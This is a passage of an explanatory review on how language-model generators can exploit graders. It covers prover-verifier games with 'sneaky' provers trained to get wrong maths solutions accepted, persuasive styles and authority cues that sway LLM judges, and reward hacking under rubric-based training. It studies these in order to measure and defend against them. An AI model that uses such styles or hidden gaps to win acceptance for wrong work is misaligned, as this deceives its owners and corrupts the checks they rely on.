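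```
value to the owner  =  q       if the solution is correct
                    =  −L × q  if the solution is wrong
```

Making the correct solution clearer raises this value from 0.6 to 0.9, while polishing the wrong solution lowers it from −0.1L to −0.9L. The objection is correct that both rewrites depend on the grader's mistakes, but clarifying the correct solution prevents mistakes, while polishing the wrong one causes them. Among correct solutions, q varies from output to output and affects what the owner gets, as running time does among right answers. This variation resembles a solver's performance profile more closely than the choice of subject did.

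Writing for a grader can still make a solution less valuable. *SLMJury* (2026) found that judges sometimes reject correct solutions with uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. Changing the notation does the owner little harm, but a generator that abandons an original method because graders reject it may discard what a mathematician most wanted to see.

Different grader errors can also affect training very differently. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a generator can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. The review also cites a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest, so clear writing may help most on hard problems.

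The overall error rate is a poor guide to this danger. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the rate of false acceptances constant and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. The more problems shared it, the more the model learned to give it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the true answer led to worse training than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it had fewer false acceptances at the start. A persuasive style could be especially easy to learn, since a generator can use it on any problem.

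### Helpful and sneaky provers

Legibility here means how easily a grader or reader can check that a correct solution is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained for it with a method adapted from a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The method has two goals:

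- **Completeness:** the prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. It earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers. The prover then trains against that verifier in both roles. Both models start the next round from their original weights, but the verifier's examples now include the latest sneaky solutions.

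A summary of this work, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three to find Shawna's age, and so gets 75 for the father's.

The main verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Ratios up to about a sixtieth gave similar results. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen training settings as a cause of these failures. They also suggest that a very small verifier may be unable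 to check the work, while a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

To test whether people could follow the solutions, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution. A prover trained only for correct answers wrote long solutions that became largely unintelligible, and OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging less optimised solutions. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved more problems.

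Training the helpful prover improved its accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone did, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The short time limit may also exaggerate the benefit of legibility, since a reader with an hour could work through a clumsy solution.

The evidence that sneaky solutions deceive people is weaker. People became worse at judging them in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

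The helpful prover's honesty depends on how it is rewarded, as two variations show. When the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right, its accuracy against the early verifiers fell below 20%. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. Training also went worse when the reward put giving a right or wrong answer, as assigned, ahead of being convincing. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, which probably let the verifier recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

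### Separating solving from explaining

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) divide the prover's work between two models. They train a solver only to give correct answers, then freeze it. A translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer instead, and it receives the true answer so that it can avoid it.

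Their theorem concerns a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators respond as well as they can. At any equilibrium, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts all of that translator's correct solutions and rejects every possible wrong solution. Conversely, any verifier and translator with these properties form an equilibrium with a suitable sneaky translator. The theorem describes ideal players and does not guarantee that training will find them.

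In the experiment, the solver and translators came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter one:

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The ordinary game did much worse here than in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, where Kim and Lee put its accuracy at 60%, against 80% for training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee suggest that their version of the game may have done worse because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test legibility on people, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

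About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and a faithful translator has to argue for those too. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators then try to get a wrong answer accepted. Their practical reward partly counters this by penalising faithful translations of wrong answers when they are unusually convincing. But the reward also gives a fixed −2 to any translation that is less convincing than the average of its group of four. In a group that small, the penalty for being too convincing can never reach −2, so a convincing translation of a wrong answer still earns more than an unconvincing one. The owner therefore depends on the verifier to reject convincing translations of wrong answers.

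### Measuring a persuasive style

Some changes in style raise acceptance of right and wrong solutions alike. To detect this, the owner can apply the same change to matched pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, and compare the effects:

```
selectivity  =  change in q on correct solutions  −  change in q on wrong solutions
```

Three invented rewrites show the range:

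| Rewrite | q if correct | q if wrong | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer steps | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.05 | +0.35 |
| Confident tone | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 |
| Hidden gaps | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.1 → 0.9 | −0.8 |

Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions, half of them correct, and the grader accepts 30 correct ones and 5 wrong ones. After the generator switches to a confident tone, the grader accepts 45 correct ones and 20 wrong ones. Both counts rise by 15, so the owner benefits only if accepting a wrong solution does less harm than accepting a correct one does good. Even then, the owner could have got the same result by lowering the grader's threshold. The generator has in effect lowered it without the owner's approval, so the 15 extra wrong solutions accepted should count as exploitation unless the owner wanted a more lenient grader.

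Differences in q can mislead near 0 and 1, where there is little room to move. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make such judgements, offers a better scale:

```
sensitivity  =  z(q if correct)  −  z(q if wrong)
```

Here z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The confident tone leaves the sensitivity at 1.53, so the grader distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but it accepts more of both.

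Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost this pattern in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, where 14 models judged answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. A plain explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 76.7% to 87.4%, and of wrong answers from 57.6% to 70.3%. Selectivity was therefore about −2 percentage points, and sensitivity showed no clear change. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect on average than plain ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so an owner who tracked only accuracy could easily have missed the increase in accepted wrong answers. But the right and wrong answers belonged to different questions, so the comparison is not fully matched.

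More explanation can also make a judge stricter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations, always showing them the evidence against each wrong one. The models caught nearly every error whether or not the writer explained how the recommendation had been checked. But as that explanation became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. This was partly because the models could not tell which restaurant each review described, and labelling the reviews reduced the problem. An owner therefore has to measure how a style affects the grader in use.

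Some formats help a grader distinguish correct work from incorrect work. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite proofs as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check each module separately. On 16 research-level proofs containing 24 known errors, a single run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a model that read the original proofs. About the same share of each method's objections were justified (77% and 76%, respectively). The benefit comes from the rewriting and the separate checks together, so a generator that wrote in this format might not provide the full benefit to an ordinary grader.

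A measure that uses only correct solutions cannot distinguish clarity from persuasion. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's correct reasoning and tested whether they could finish the problem. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39), though the third most accurate of the 12 models helped most. Because the test used only correct reasoning, it doesn't show whether the weaker models would follow bad reasoning just as readily.

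### What else sways language-model judges

Many other features can change a verdict without changing the answer. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording raised the scores of incorrect mathematics solutions with all 14 judges tested. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels about who wrote a response, or when, swayed the judges. The labels never appeared in the judges' explanations, so an owner who read those explanations would not learn what had influenced the verdict.

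In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added invented scholarly authority to wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, and a warning about this bias raised the figure to 90.6%. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, improved from 51.0% to 74.8%. The right answers had no added authority, so we can't tell from these figures whether the same cues would help right answers as much.

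Newer judges still have this problem. Across twelve bias tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), irrelevant changes altered 9.7% of verdicts beyond chance for the median 2026 language-model judge, compared with 8.7% for the older GPT-4o. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more capable judges were less biased, but one of the stronger ones still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of two answers was reversed.

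These errors often favour acceptance. In *SLMJury*, 60% to 65% of the mistakes by the three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers.

### When nobody can settle the truth

An essay or a piece of advice may have no set of correct and incorrect outputs on which to compare changes in q, so the owner needs another standard.

Expert review is the obvious substitute, but experts disagree even about mathematics. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. The experts agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades. Essays rarely have such a precise marking scheme, so one expert's opinion of one essay is weak evidence of a small improvement. Averaging many opinions reduces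 the noise, but not a bias that the experts share, such as a preference for agreement.

Delayed outcomes can settle some questions about advice. If better advice raises the share of job applicants who get an offer from 50% to 60%, a randomised trial would need about 390 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial is practical for an occasional audit but too slow for scoring every output. The outcome also has to be what the owner cares about. Scoring advice by customers' later satisfaction may reward flattery as much as good advice. For many essays, the only outcome is their effect on readers.

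Using several graders helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 89.6% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives a formula for judges whose errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the three judges' majority is right only 81.6% of the time, and even an unlimited number of judges would reach only about 83%. When no verdict is right or wrong, a larger panel can only give a better estimate of what judges of that kind think.

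A panel of judges can still expose a generator that exploits one particular grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using lists of criteria that a good response should meet. The paper used a panel of stronger judges as a proxy for the truth and measured the share of newly credited criteria that the panel would not have credited. With a weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. This comparison detects only departures from the panel's judgement, so it would miss any tricks the generator could learn that also work on the panel.

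Separate criteria also let the owner use different standards for different parts of an output. Someone can check whether an essay quotes its sources accurately, and a doctor can check whether medical advice mentions a dangerous drug interaction. For those parts, the owner can again compare how a style affects right and wrong claims. Whether the essay is moving is a matter of taste, like the raters' preference for lists, so the owner can leave that judgment to a panel of intended readers.
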